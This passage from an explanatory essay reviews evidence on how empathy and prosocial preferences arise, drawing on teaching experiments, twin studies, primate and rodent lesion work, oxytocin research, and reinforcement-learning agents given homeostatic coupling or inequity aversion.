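### Learning how much to feel

Teaching experiments come closest to showing a social response change as it happens. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), women watched videos of people receiving painful electrical stimulation and rated how bad they felt, from 0 to 100. They then saw ratings that were presented as other viewers' but generated by a computer program. The program set these ratings consistently above each woman's starting level in one group and below it in the other.

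In the first of four studies, with 52 women, ratings rose in the first group and fell in the second. The changes carried over to videos of new people, for which the women saw no one else's ratings. Two further studies replicated the result. Scores on questionnaires about conformity and the wish to look good did not predict how much a woman's ratings changed, although questionnaires may miss a tendency to do what the experimenter seems to want.

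Zhou and colleagues explain the change with the prediction-error rule, applied to a woman's predictions of the other viewer's ratings. The errors also move her own rating, with recent errors counting most. In simplified form:

change in own rating = W × (latest error + γ × the one before + γ² × the one before that + …)

Suppose she expects 50 and sees 70, with a learning rate of 0.3, W at 0.2 and γ at 0.8. The first error is 20, which raises her own rating by 4. Her prediction moves to 56, so if she sees 70 again the error is 14, and her own rating is now 0.2 × (14 + 0.8 × 20), or 6 points above where it started. The fitted model accounted for about a fifth of the variation in women's ratings, so much of the change from one video to the next had other causes. If γ is below 1, the formula implies that the change fades once the other viewer becomes predictable, so it explains how a change builds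 up better than how one could last.

The women who had seen high ratings offered 26 minutes of their time to help the person in pain, up from 21. Those who had seen a few companions give low ratings reported feeling less, but on average still offered about as much time as before.

### Learning what counts as unfair

In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), adults learned to reject divisions in their own favour. In the first experiment, 200 participants began by accepting or rejecting splits of a dollar in the ultimatum game. They then made the same choices on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and found out after each choice what the Teacher would have preferred. Half had a Teacher who rejected only low offers, and half had one who also rejected offers that were too generous. Finally, all participants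 played for themselves again.

Participants with the stricter Teacher became more willing to reject offers that favored them. Their rejection rate rose 10 percentage points more than the other group's for 70-cent offers and 15 points more for 90-cent offers. They also came to rate these offers as less fair.

Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how participants learned the Teacher's preferences. In simple reward learning, each offer has its own values for accepting and rejecting, so finding out that the Teacher rejects 90 cents doesn't help participants predict the response to 70 cents. In the model that fitted best, participants estimate how much envy and guilt the Teacher feels, using a version of Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. A rejection of 90 cents raises the estimate of guilt, which also makes a rejection of 70 cents more likely.

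This is more than learning from reward, but it need not involve dedicated circuitry. People also work out a friend's taste in films from a few examples and use it to guess whether the friend will like a new one. The model describes how participants learned what the Teacher wanted, but not why they adopted the preference as their own. They may have changed their minds about fairness or concluded that rejecting generous offers was the proper way to play.

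Evidence from chimpanzees is much more limited. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and seven-year-old children chose more generously after others had been generous to them, while five-year-olds did not. The chimpanzees may have learned a more generous habit, or they may just have been returning a favour.

### What twin studies add

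Genetic studies seem at first to contradict all this evidence of learning. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in empathy, and both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, genes probably explain the difference. A simple estimate of *heritability*, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is:

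heritability = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)

If the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, for example, heritability is 0.4. In *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled twin studies and estimated heritability at 48 per cent for sharing others' emotions and 27 per cent for understanding them. In *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, Warrier, Toro and colleagues (2018) looked at common genetic variants in almost 47,000 people. Together the variants accounted for about 11 per cent of the differences in questionnaire scores, and no single variant had a clear effect.

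Genes evidently matter, but heritability describes differences between people, not how a trait develops in any one of them. Reading ability is heritable too, although writing is too recent for a reading circuit to have evolved. Conversely, almost everyone inherits two legs, but the number of legs has low heritability because most differences in it come from accidents.

Inherited differences in general learning could produce heritable differences in empathy by themselves. If two children learn to link a wince with pain by the prediction-error rule, one with an inherited learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.3, the same five experiences would bring the first child's link to 41 per cent of full strength and the second's to 83 per cent. In a twin study, this would count as a genetic difference in empathy, even though neither child inherited anything specific to other people's pain. Genes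 that affect sociability could have a similar effect, because a child who seeks out company has more chances to learn from it.

Better evidence of dedicated circuitry would be a genetic variant that changed people's responses to distress but not their learning about food, their attention or their general sociability. Such a specific effect would be hard to find because so many variants each make a tiny difference.

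### What the learners already had

Experience changes whom an animal or person helps, how strongly they respond and which ways of dividing a reward they will accept. Spending two weeks with one black-and-white rat led rats to help strangers of that strain too, and a short game led some adults to turn down money.

No one has shown that experience can create concern for others in an animal that began with none. The fostered rats had grown up with a mother and littermates, the orphaned bonobos had known their mothers and then human carers, and the adults in the teaching experiments had spent decades among other people. They might all have started with a built-in social reward, but they also had plenty of time to learn one. Rearing studies can't easily separate these possibilities, because a young mammal can't survive without care, and any care gives it something to learn from.

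## Brain recordings, lesions and drug studies

Rearing studies leave it unclear whether concern for others is learned. Researchers can also damage or silence a small part of an adult brain and see whether the animal stops responding to others but still learns normally about its own food.

Most of this research concerns the *anterior cingulate cortex*, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that responds to one's own and others' rewards and pain. It includes a groove, the cingulate sulcus, and a ridge beside it, the cingulate gyrus, which seem to have different functions.

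### Neurons that respond to a partner's juice

In *vicarious reinforcement*, an animal learns to value an event because the event brings another individual a reward. To study this, researchers seat two macaques near each other, with one facing a screen. Each picture on the screen signals juice for that monkey, for its partner, or for neither. *The role of the midcingulate cortex in monitoring others' decisions* reports that Chang and colleagues recorded from single neurons during such a task. Some neurons in the cingulate gyrus changed their firing when the partner got juice but not when the monkey itself did.

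The "neither" trials are an important control. A neuron that responds whenever the monkey gets no juice will also respond when the partner gets it instead, so without those trials the neuron would seem to register the partner's reward. Lockwood, Apps and Chang (2020), in *Is There a 'Social' Brain?*, describe where each kind of response was most common.

| What the neuron registers | Juice for self | Juice for partner | Juice for neither | Where most common |
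|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Responds | – | – | Orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes |
| Missed reward | – | Responds | Responds | Cingulate sulcus |
| Partner's reward | – | Responds | – | Cingulate gyrus |
| Shared reward | Responds | Responds | – | Cingulate gyrus |

Millidge's spillover argument is that the brain uses nearly the same code for one's own reward and another's, so it predicts the shared responses. It fits less well with neurons that respond only to the partner's reward. Neither kind of neuron shows that the monkey likes its partner to have juice, because the activity could equally reflect dislike of a rival's gain.

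The monkeys' choices suggest that they sometimes want a partner to get juice and sometimes don't. *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences* (Basile, Schafroth and colleagues, 2020) reports that the monkeys preferred juice for the partner to juice for neither, but preferred juice for themselves alone to juice for both. Both preferences disappeared when a jar replaced the partner. A built-in reward of fixed size for a partner's juice can't explain why the monkeys favored giving the partner juice in one choice and avoided it in the other. They may have treated the partner as a rival only when they were getting juice too.

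*Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* reports that neurons in the amygdala responded to the amount of juice but not to who received it. The amygdala may still contribute to social choices through its connections. Its activity becomes more coordinated with that of the cingulate gyrus when monkeys choose generously, and less so when they don't. Basile and colleagues also cite recordings from a repeated cooperation game, in which the activity of some cingulate neurons reflected what the partner was likely to do next.

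### Three monkeys with cingulate lesions

A neuron can respond when a partner gets juice even if the monkey doesn't need that neuron to value the partner's reward. Basile and colleagues therefore tested six male rhesus macaques before and after destroying much of the anterior cingulate cortex in three of them. They used a toxin that kills neurons but spares the nerve fibres passing through the area.

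Each monkey worked with a familiar partner. An abstract shape appeared on the screen and then rotated to one of three positions, which meant juice for the monkey, for its partner, or for neither. To accept the offer, the monkey kept looking at the shape and then looked at a target. To refuse, it looked away. Accepting either of the last two offers brought the monkey nothing, and refusing either led to the same five-second wait. The researchers measured its preference like this:

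preference = share of partner offers accepted − share of "neither" offers accepted

They also muffled the juice valves and played the same recorded click after every accepted offer, so the monkeys could not simply have learned to like a sound, as the chimpanzees in Horner's experiment might have when they heard someone unwrapping fruit.

| Monkeys | Preference before | Preference afterwards, old shape | Monkeys that learned the preference with a new shape |
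|---|---|---|---|
| Three without surgery | 0.11 | 0.14 | 2 of 3 |
| Three with lesions | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 of 3 |

With the old shape, each lesioned monkey still had a significant preference for its partner to get juice. With the new shape, none developed this preference even after 40 sessions, although monkeys had typically needed only about 20 before surgery. But the lesioned monkeys learned within one session which position brought juice to themselves, and they accepted 97 per cent of those offers.

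This pattern suggests a specialised part within an otherwise general learning process. In the prediction-error rule, where the error is R − V, the cingulate cortex might supply R when the reward goes to somebody else. It might instead compute the error for somebody else's reward, or keep track of who got the juice. Basile and colleagues consider all three possibilities but can't tell from their experiment which is correct.

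The old preference may have survived because the shape itself had become attractive. If so, the preference would fade slowly once the partner's juice no longer counted as a reward, which is compatible with the numbers. Suppose each session closes 9 per cent of the gap between a cue's value and the reward that follows it. Starting from zero, the cue would reach 85 per cent of its full value in 20 sessions, about as long as the monkeys typically took to learn. If the reward then stopped, a preference of 0.13 would average 0.06 over the next 20 sessions, the same as the observed figure. But it would fall to about 0.02 by the last session, so a preference that held steady throughout would count against this explanation.

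The biggest weakness is the small sample of three lesioned monkeys and three controls. Only two monkeys, both controls, learned the preference with the new shape. If the lesions had no effect, there would still be a one in five chance that both learners were controls. Even if all three controls and no lesioned monkeys had learned it, the probability of that split by chance would be one in 20. One lesioned monkey also came close to a significant preference (p = 0.075).

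The two kinds of learning also differed greatly in difficulty. A mild general learning problem could prevent a faint preference that takes 20 sessions to develop without visibly affecting one that takes a single session. A fairer comparison would use a cue that rarely brought the monkey juice, so that the monkey learned about its own reward just as slowly.

In the control sessions, a jar collected the juice instead of a partner. With the new cues, none of the control monkeys learned to prefer filling the jar, but two of the lesioned monkeys did, weakly but reliably, and the third showed a similar trend. Basile and colleagues did not expect this and leave it to future research. The result fits poorly with the idea that the lesion affected only social value, but it suggests that these monkeys could still learn a weak preference between two cues that brought them nothing.

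The monkeys might also have valued their partner's juice as much as ever but failed to connect the new cues with the partner. Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020) raise this possibility in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, a commentary on the experiment. They cite a brain-imaging study in which the cingulate gyrus registered prediction errors when people learned that a picture went with a stranger's name, but not when they learned that a picture went with their own.

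The monkeys' pupils provide some evidence against this explanation. Before surgery, their pupils were wider when nobody was about to get juice than when the partner was, and this difference did not appear with the jar. All three lesioned monkeys still showed the difference with the new cues. Some part of their brains had apparently learned what the cues meant for the partner, even though this did not affect their choices.

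Another possibility is that the lesioned monkeys lost interest in their partners. In earlier experiments, monkeys with damage to the gyrus paid less attention to other monkeys but reacted normally to a snake, while damage to the sulcus did not have this effect. A monkey that ignores its partner has little chance to learn from the partner's rewards. In the juice experiment, the monkeys could look wherever they liked for a second after each outcome, so their gaze could show whether the lesioned ones had stopped watching.

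### People with prefrontal damage

Studies of human patients can be larger, although researchers can't choose where the damage is. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people with damage to the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, an area they define as including part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The comparison groups were 21 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 with no brain damage.

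Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which earned points 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Depending on the block, the points became money for the participant, became money for an anonymous stranger, or were worth nothing. When playing for the stranger, the patients with prefrontal damage picked the better symbol in 57 per cent of trials, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.057). They did better when the points were worthless. Both comparison groups did about as well for the stranger as they did when the points were worthless.

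Gueguen and colleagues fitted a version of the prediction-error rule with one learning rate for outcomes at least as good as expected (α⁺) and another for worse ones (α⁻). When learning for the stranger, the patients had an unusually low α⁺ compared with learning for no one, and an unusually high α⁻ compared with learning for themselves. If a symbol pays off with probability p, its value settles on average at:

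p × α⁺ / (p × α⁺ + (1 − p) × α⁻)

With equal learning rates, the values of the two symbols settle at 0.75 and 0.25. If α⁺ is 0.1 and α⁻ is 0.3, they settle at 0.5 and 0.1. The learner then undervalues both symbols, and the difference that should guide the choice shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

The patients did worse when points went to a stranger than when they went to no one. The damage may have made it harder to keep track of outcomes that belonged to someone else. No longer finding a stranger's gain rewarding would not explain the difference, because someone indifferent to the stranger should treat both kinds of points alike. The patients' ratings of their own empathy did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, although people may not notice or report a change in their empathy.

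The problem also extended beyond learning for others. People in both comparison groups chose more accurately for themselves than for no one, but the patients with prefrontal damage did not. A map of the injuries linked learning for others more specifically to the cingulate gyrus and to the subgenual cingulate cortex, which lies lower down. But nearly all the injuries followed bleeding around the brain, which tends to damage certain areas together, so the map can't cleanly separate the effects of damage to neighbouring areas.

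### Shared pain in rats and mice

Researchers can temporarily silence a brain region in a rodent and test how the same animal responds to its own pain and to another's. According to Lockwood and colleagues, 27 per cent of neurons in one study of the rat anterior cingulate responded specifically to another rat's pain, 12 per cent only to the rat's own, and 34 per cent to both. The neurons that responded to both did not respond to a sound the rat had learned to fear, so they were not responding to unpleasant things in general.

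Silencing the anterior cingulate made rats freeze less when another rat received shocks, but they still froze at a frightening sound. They also stopped avoiding actions that hurt another rat. In other experiments, rodents with an inactive anterior cingulate could not learn to fear a place or signal by watching another animal get shocked, but they could still learn from being shocked themselves. Damage to the amygdala impaired both kinds of learning.

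This is stronger evidence for a specialised part than the monkey experiment, because the two kinds of fear learning are more similar to each other than learning about one's own juice is to learning about a partner's. But learning from one's own shock is still easier, because a shock is harder to ignore than a companion's squeal. The contrast with the amygdala also suggests that the two kinds of fear learning rely on many of the same mechanisms.

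*Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes a similar result in mice that lack a particular calcium channel in the anterior cingulate. It suggests that the brain reused circuits for the animal's own pain to register the pain of others. That reuse might have happened during evolution, or in each animal's lifetime through the kind of associative learning that Heyes uses to explain mirror neurons.

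### Comforting in voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. In one set of experiments, researchers took a vole away from its companion and either left it alone or gave it five mild foot shocks. When the two met again, the companion groomed a shocked vole sooner and for longer than an unshocked one, although it had not seen the shocks.

The companion's presence seems to help. Voles that rested alone after a shock were more anxious than usual in a maze, but those that spent the same five minutes with a companion were not. The experimenters decided which voles had company, which avoids a problem with the ape studies, where bystanders may approach victims that are already calming down.

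Contact may help the companion too. The companion's level of a stress hormone rose and closely matched the shocked vole's when a perforated barrier separated them, but didn't rise when they could touch. A vole might therefore groom another to relieve its own distress, one of the explanations the ape studies could not test.

Prairie voles comforted relatives, mates and cage mates by grooming them, but did not comfort strangers. Meadow voles, a closely related species that doesn't form pairs, did not increase their grooming. The difference suggests that prairie voles inherit something that meadow voles lack. But prairie vole pups also grow up with two parents and meadow vole pups with one, so upbringing could contribute to the difference. Researchers could test this by having each species raise the other's pups, as they have done with strains of rats.

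In *Helping behavior in prairie voles* (Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2022), voles could open a door to let a companion escape from water. They opened it faster as the sessions went on, but not if the companion was dry. They must have learned how to work the door, since voles are not born with this skill, and their learning depended on the companion's distress. The result fits a built-in reward for ending that distress, combined with general learning about how to end it. It would also fit a learned reward, if earlier experience had taught the voles that a calm companion is better company.

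Comforting also involves brain regions outside the cingulate cortex. Mice groom and lick cage mates that have had surgery. *Paraventricular thalamic nucleus plays a critical role in consolation and anxious behaviors* reports that destroying neurons in part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, reduced this behavior. The lesions also prevented activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the general reward system. But the mice with lesions became less anxious too, so they may have groomed less because their cage mate's state upset them less.

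*Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on mandarin voles, which also form pairs. When the researchers silenced nerve fibres that release serotonin in the anterior cingulate, the voles spent less time grooming distressed companions. The circuit also affects sociability in general, so its role is not limited to comforting.

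### What oxytocin contributes

Oxytocin, the hormone that researchers have linked to vampire bats' donations of blood, also carries signals within the brain. Prairie voles normally groom a companion more when it is distressed. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors throughout the brain abolished this extra grooming but didn't change the voles' ordinary grooming. Injecting the drug into the anterior cingulate alone also abolished the extra grooming, while injecting it into a neighbouring area had no effect.

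The drug may have stopped the voles from caring about their companion or from recognising it. *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress* describes mice that can't produce oxytocin and don't recognise their littermates, even after repeated meetings, unless researchers give them the hormone. Prairie voles comfort only animals they know, so voles that couldn't recognise their companion wouldn't comfort it. Their ordinary grooming wouldn't reveal the problem, because they groom strangers about as much as companions when no animal is distressed.

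In the first case, oxytocin would support a social motive. In the second, it would provide a social input, the companion's identity, and general learning could supply the motive. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by injecting the drug into the anterior cingulate and testing whether the vole can still tell its companion from a stranger.

Genetic experiments give another reason for caution. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and that both males and females still formed pair bonds, although earlier drug studies had suggested that females need oxytocin to bond with a mate. The voles' brains may have compensated as they developed, or the drugs may have affected more than the oxytocin receptor, so a drug's effect on comforting needs a genetic check as well. The receptor still matters,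 since voles without it show less interest in new companions.

Oxytocin's effects also depend on where in the brain it acts. According to *Dissecting social decision-making*, infusing it into the amygdala made monkeys more likely to choose rewards for a partner. In rats, blocking oxytocin receptors in the insula changed whether they approached or avoided a stressed companion, and the effect depended on the companion's age. Because oxytocin can promote both approach and avoidance, it probably adjusts how an animal responds to others rather than making every response kinder.

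### One reward system or separate social circuits

Under the *common currency* hypothesis, the brain values all options, social or not, on a single scale. This would let a monkey weigh its own juice against its partner's. The competing hypothesis is that group life led to the evolution of separate circuits for social decisions.

Martinez‐Saito and Gorina (2022), in *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty*, combined 50 brain-imaging studies of people to look for such circuits. In some, participants learned by observing other people, and in the rest no other person was involved. Social and nonsocial prediction errors were both associated with activity in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. One method of combining the studies found no region that was more active for social errors. A second method, which also used the size of the effects, found one small region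 in the right prefrontal cortex.

This favours a largely shared system but is only weak evidence against specialised neurons. Brain imaging averages over many thousands of cells, so it could easily fail to distinguish social neurons from non-social ones beside them. In many of the social studies, participants had to learn *from* other people, for example by predicting their choices, which need not involve caring what those people get.

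Lockwood and colleagues think the answer depends on whether the question is about a special place in the brain or a special computation, a distinction they borrow from the neuroscientist David Marr.

Some researchers regard the cingulate gyrus as the best candidate for dedicated social circuitry. It seems to apply the same prediction-error rule to other people's rewards that other regions apply to one's own. The striatum, by contrast, tracks prediction errors whether or not they concern anyone else. On this view the two hypotheses are compatible, because the gyrus could compute the value of a partner's juice and pass the result to a common system for comparison.

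The best candidate for a special computation is reasoning about what others think. Lockwood and colleagues describe a game in which an employee wants to work only when the employer is going to inspect. Simple reward learning would track which choice had paid off. Participants' choices fitted better with a rule that also allows for their influence on the employer. In simplified form:

new chance of inspection = old chance + α × (what the employer did − old chance) − K × (what I did − what the employer expected me to do)

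Here an inspection or a day's work counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and K is the weight given to one's own influence. Suppose the employee expects an inspection with a probability of 0.5, and both α and K are 0.2. If the employer doesn't inspect, the second term lowers the employee's estimate to 0.4. If the employee also worked, and the employer had expected that with a probability of 0.5, the last term lowers the estimate to 0.3, because a pleasantly surprised employer is less likely to inspect next time. The last term seems to have no use in learning about a fruit tree, but none of the responses to juice, pain or distress described here seems to need such a rule.

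A recent experiment on people used this distinction to test moral judgement. In Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, participants looked at pairs of pictures and judged either which one showed the worse moral violation or which one covered more of the background. The researchers defined the difficulty, or "conflict", of each choice by how close the two pictures were:

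conflict = 100 − difference between the two pictures

If a participant had rated the two violations at 80 and 60 out of 100, the moral conflict was 80. One model fitted both kinds of choice, with evidence building up unevenly until it reaches a threshold, and more slowly when conflict is high. People who were cautious in one task also tended to be cautious in the other. But no brain region responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. Greater moral conflict went with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the back of the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Greater perceptual conflict went with more activity in visual areas and less in the front of that junction.

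Zhu and colleagues conclude that moral choices use the same computation in different places, which supports the hypothesis of separate social circuits. The shared computation is well supported, but the claim about different places needs another comparison. Judging a moral violation requires understanding what is happening in a picture, while judging the picture's size does not. A non-social judgement that also depends on meaning, such as which of two machines is more likely to break down, might differ from judging size in much the same way. Neither choice brought anyone a reward, so the experiment is also not a strong test of whether the brain puts social and other rewards on a common scale.

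Lockwood and colleagues leave open whether specialised social regions are innate or arise through associative learning. Rats, macaques and people all use the anterior cingulate when responding to others, which suggests that they inherited something in common. It could be a social function, or just wiring that brings information about rewards and pain together with information about other animals, so that learning tends to produce the same specialisation in the same place.

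The macaques in the lesion experiment were about six and a half years old on average and had lived around other monkeys. Recordings from infants would be more informative. If neurons in the gyrus responded to a companion's milk before the infant had ever fed in company, learning from shared meals could not explain the response. If the neurons began to respond only after many shared meals, and reversed their response when more milk for a companion reliably meant less for the infant, general learning would be the better explanation.

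## Artificial agents trained by reward

A simulated agent starts with only what its programmer writes, whereas the macaques in the brain studies had primate brains and years of social experience. If agents with no social reward learn to help each other, general learning is enough under those conditions. If they help only after the programmer adds a social reward, self-interest alone was not enough to produce helping in that simulation.

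Most of the agents described here learn by methods related to the prediction-error rule. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, takes in what the agent can observe and selects an action. Training adjusts the numbers so that actions leading to more reward become more likely.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

De Waal found that capuchins separated by a mesh share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man built a very simple version of this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended it in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, and only food restores it. The Possessor can eat, which sets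 its own energy to High, or pass the food, which does the same for the Partner. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor's reward is *homeostatic*, which means that it depends on keeping an internal state near a set point. A quantity called the drive measures how far the state is from where it should be, and the agent earns reward when the drive falls:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

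The constant β only sets the scale, so we can take it as 1. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. Going from Low to High therefore gives a reward of 2.94, and going from High to Low gives a reward of −2.94.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. Some could observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. Others had *homeostatic coupling*, which they call affective empathy and which adds half the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

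drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

| Condition | Observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive added to its own | Learned to feed Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | No | Yes | Yes, often when the Partner didn't need it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more regard to need |

Calculating one step ahead explains this pattern. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes and it earns 0. If it passes the food, it runs a 10 per cent risk of going Low itself, which lowers its expected reward by 0.29. Without coupling it gets nothing in return, even if it can see the Partner's energy. With coupling it also earns half of 2.94, so passing is worth about 1.18. If the Partner is already High, the coupled Possessor does slightly better by eating. A Possessor that can't observe the Partner's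 energy can't tell these cases apart, so it has to feed the Partner more often than necessary.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the experiment. The Partner can never do anything for the Possessor, so a self-interested Possessor has no reason to feed it. The run ends if the Partner starves, but the Possessor loses no reward, because a well-fed agent earns nothing more by continuing to eat. The design therefore almost guaranteed that observing the Partner would not be enough to make the Possessor feed it.

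The second world has the same limitation. The Possessor has to carry food from one end of a row of five positions to the trapped Partner at the other. Energy is now continuous, falling by 0.003 with each step and rising by 0.1 with each meal. Again, only the coupled Possessors learned to help.

The third world is a fairer test because both agents can move, eat and share food in an open field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it, and accidents occasionally drop a healthy agent to that level. One coupled agent fetched food for its immobilised companion and got it moving again. A selfish agent has a reason to help in this world, since it may need rescuing later, but the agents without coupling still did not learn to help.

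But the agents had only a weak incentive to help each other. Each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps, and the agents' discount factor of 0.99 made a reward 100 steps away worth only about a third of an immediate one. From those two settings, I calculate that being rescued after the next accident was worth about a twentieth as much as being rescued now. These learners did not discover mutual aid when its reward was so small and so delayed.

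### Reading a partner's expression

Real animals cannot directly observe each other's energy levels, so in the 2025 version each agent shows an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network generates from its energy. The Possessor uses its own energy and expression to train a decoder that estimates energy from an expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the estimate in place of the Partner's true energy.

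This resembles Heyes's Learned Matching, but the task is easier for the Possessor than for an infant, because the Possessor observes its whole expression without a caregiver imitating it.

The Possessor learns the decoder and learns when to fetch and pass food, but Yoshida and Man supply the coupling, its weight of 0.5, and an expression generator that is identical in both agents. Because the coupling is a built-in reward, further learning does not gradually remove it, as Byrnes expects learning to do with spillover.

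Yoshida and Man also tested untrained decoders with random settings. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95 per cent intervals. In the cognitive and full conditions shown, the Possessor observed the decoded energy.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
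| Full | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Partners in the cognitive condition seem to have received almost no food. Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition, but in the affective condition the intervals overlap too much to tell whether it helped.

Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to work. They suggest that the result is related to energy being continuous, because the effect did not appear in the High-or-Low world. Their formula for drive may also contribute. Drive is the square of the estimated energy, so a random decoder only has to output numbers that move towards zero as the Partner eats. Some random decoders will do that by chance, which would also explain the wide intervals. If so, a coupled agent can help without estimating its partner's energy accurately, as long as its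 estimates happen to change in the right direction.

An earlier design left more to learning. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), a robot shares a small grid with a cat, and a collision harms one of them, depending on their positions. The robot learns from its own reward which situations are dangerous. The program then swaps the two animals' places in an imagined scene and asks how good the cat's position would be for the robot:

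value = s × value of own position + (1 − s) × value of the other's position

With the selfishness weight s at 1, the robot often harmed the cat, and this even helped it, because the cat was the only danger to it. With lower values of s, the robot learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. So the robot learned what harm is, but the programmers supplied both the swap and the instruction to give the result some weight.

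### A built-in dislike of inequality

Coupling makes another's gain attractive. Inequity aversion can make it unattractive, as with the capuchins, but it can also support cooperation. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for having less or more than others to the rewards of agents in two games. Because the agents earn rewards at different times, the penalties are based on running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

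Five agents play each game, and each apple an agent collects earns it a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, and clearing waste earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the target's. Ordinary self-interested learners did badly at both games.

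Disliking being ahead worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents began cleaning regularly. An agent with this dislike can reduce its discomfort by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others. Disliking being behind did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single agent with that dislike was enough to protect the orchard, because it fined agents that took too many apples. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

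Both penalties helped because they arrived early. The harm from overharvesting appears long after the act, when a learner can hardly connect the two, whereas inequality appears at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. An aversion to inequality could therefore be useful to an animal that is poor at foreseeing consequences. This is a more specific reason for the aversion to evolve than the general claim that it protects cooperators.

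Hughes and colleagues also gave one agent in each pair an option the capuchins never had, a button that removed a better-supplied partner's apples but brought the agent no benefit. Unlike ordinary learners, envious agents pressed it. In another version, agents that disliked being ahead gave away some of their own apples. Both kinds of agent behave as the economic definition requires, which shows what a built-in aversion would look like in a test where refusing or giving changes the partner's share.

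### Letting the social reward evolve

Hughes and colleagues chose the penalties by hand, whereas *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used simulated evolution. Each agent's reward was its own apples plus the output of a small reward network, based on how well all five players had recently done. Agents learned within their lifetimes, while the reward networks' settings mutated and spread according to how many apples they brought in.

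When each agent had its own reward network and met the others at random, the networks tended to evolve to reward selfish behaviour. The agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without such a network, and only moderately better in Harvest. An agent rewarded for others' success spends time cleaning while its neighbours eat, so its reward network spreads less.

Social rewards evolved when cooperative agents were grouped with other cooperative agents, so that they mostly benefited each other. They also evolved when all five players in a game had the same reward network and it was selected by the group's total reward. Both methods did about as well as the hand-made inequity aversion. In Cleanup, a fairly simple network that made other agents' rewards rewarding was enough, but Harvest seemed to need a more complicated one.

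This shows that selection can produce a built-in social reward, but only if its benefits go mostly to others who carry it. Primates could meet that condition by living with relatives, although Wang and colleagues did not simulate kinship. Their second method also has no close parallel in nature, because the program scored the group directly and gave every agent the same reward network.

### Cooperation without a social reward

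In all these experiments, agents failed when they were rewarded only for their own gains and succeeded when they were also given a social reward. But an agent can succeed without a social reward if its partners respond to how it treats them.

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two learners take turns as proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, rewarding each only with its own share. The proposer could offer a small, equal or overgenerous share, and the responder could set any of these as its minimum. When the learners changed their estimates slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight, they mostly settled on equal splits.

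The responder learns to refuse because refusing can raise later offers. Suppose it expects 0.3 a round for accepting low offers, or nothing this round and 0.5 in every later round if it refuses once. With a discount factor of γ, and leaving out the exchange of roles, the two are worth:

accept: 0.3 / (1 − γ)

refuse once: 0.5 × γ / (1 − γ)

Refusing a low offer brings more reward if the discount factor γ is above 0.6 and the proposer then offers more. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, short-sighted or forgetful learners usually settled on the low offer. An agent with no dislike of inequality can therefore refuse an offer as a bargaining move, even if the refusal looks like indignation. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives learners fairness as a second objective alongside their own payoff, which makes it harder to tell how fair they would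 have become without it.

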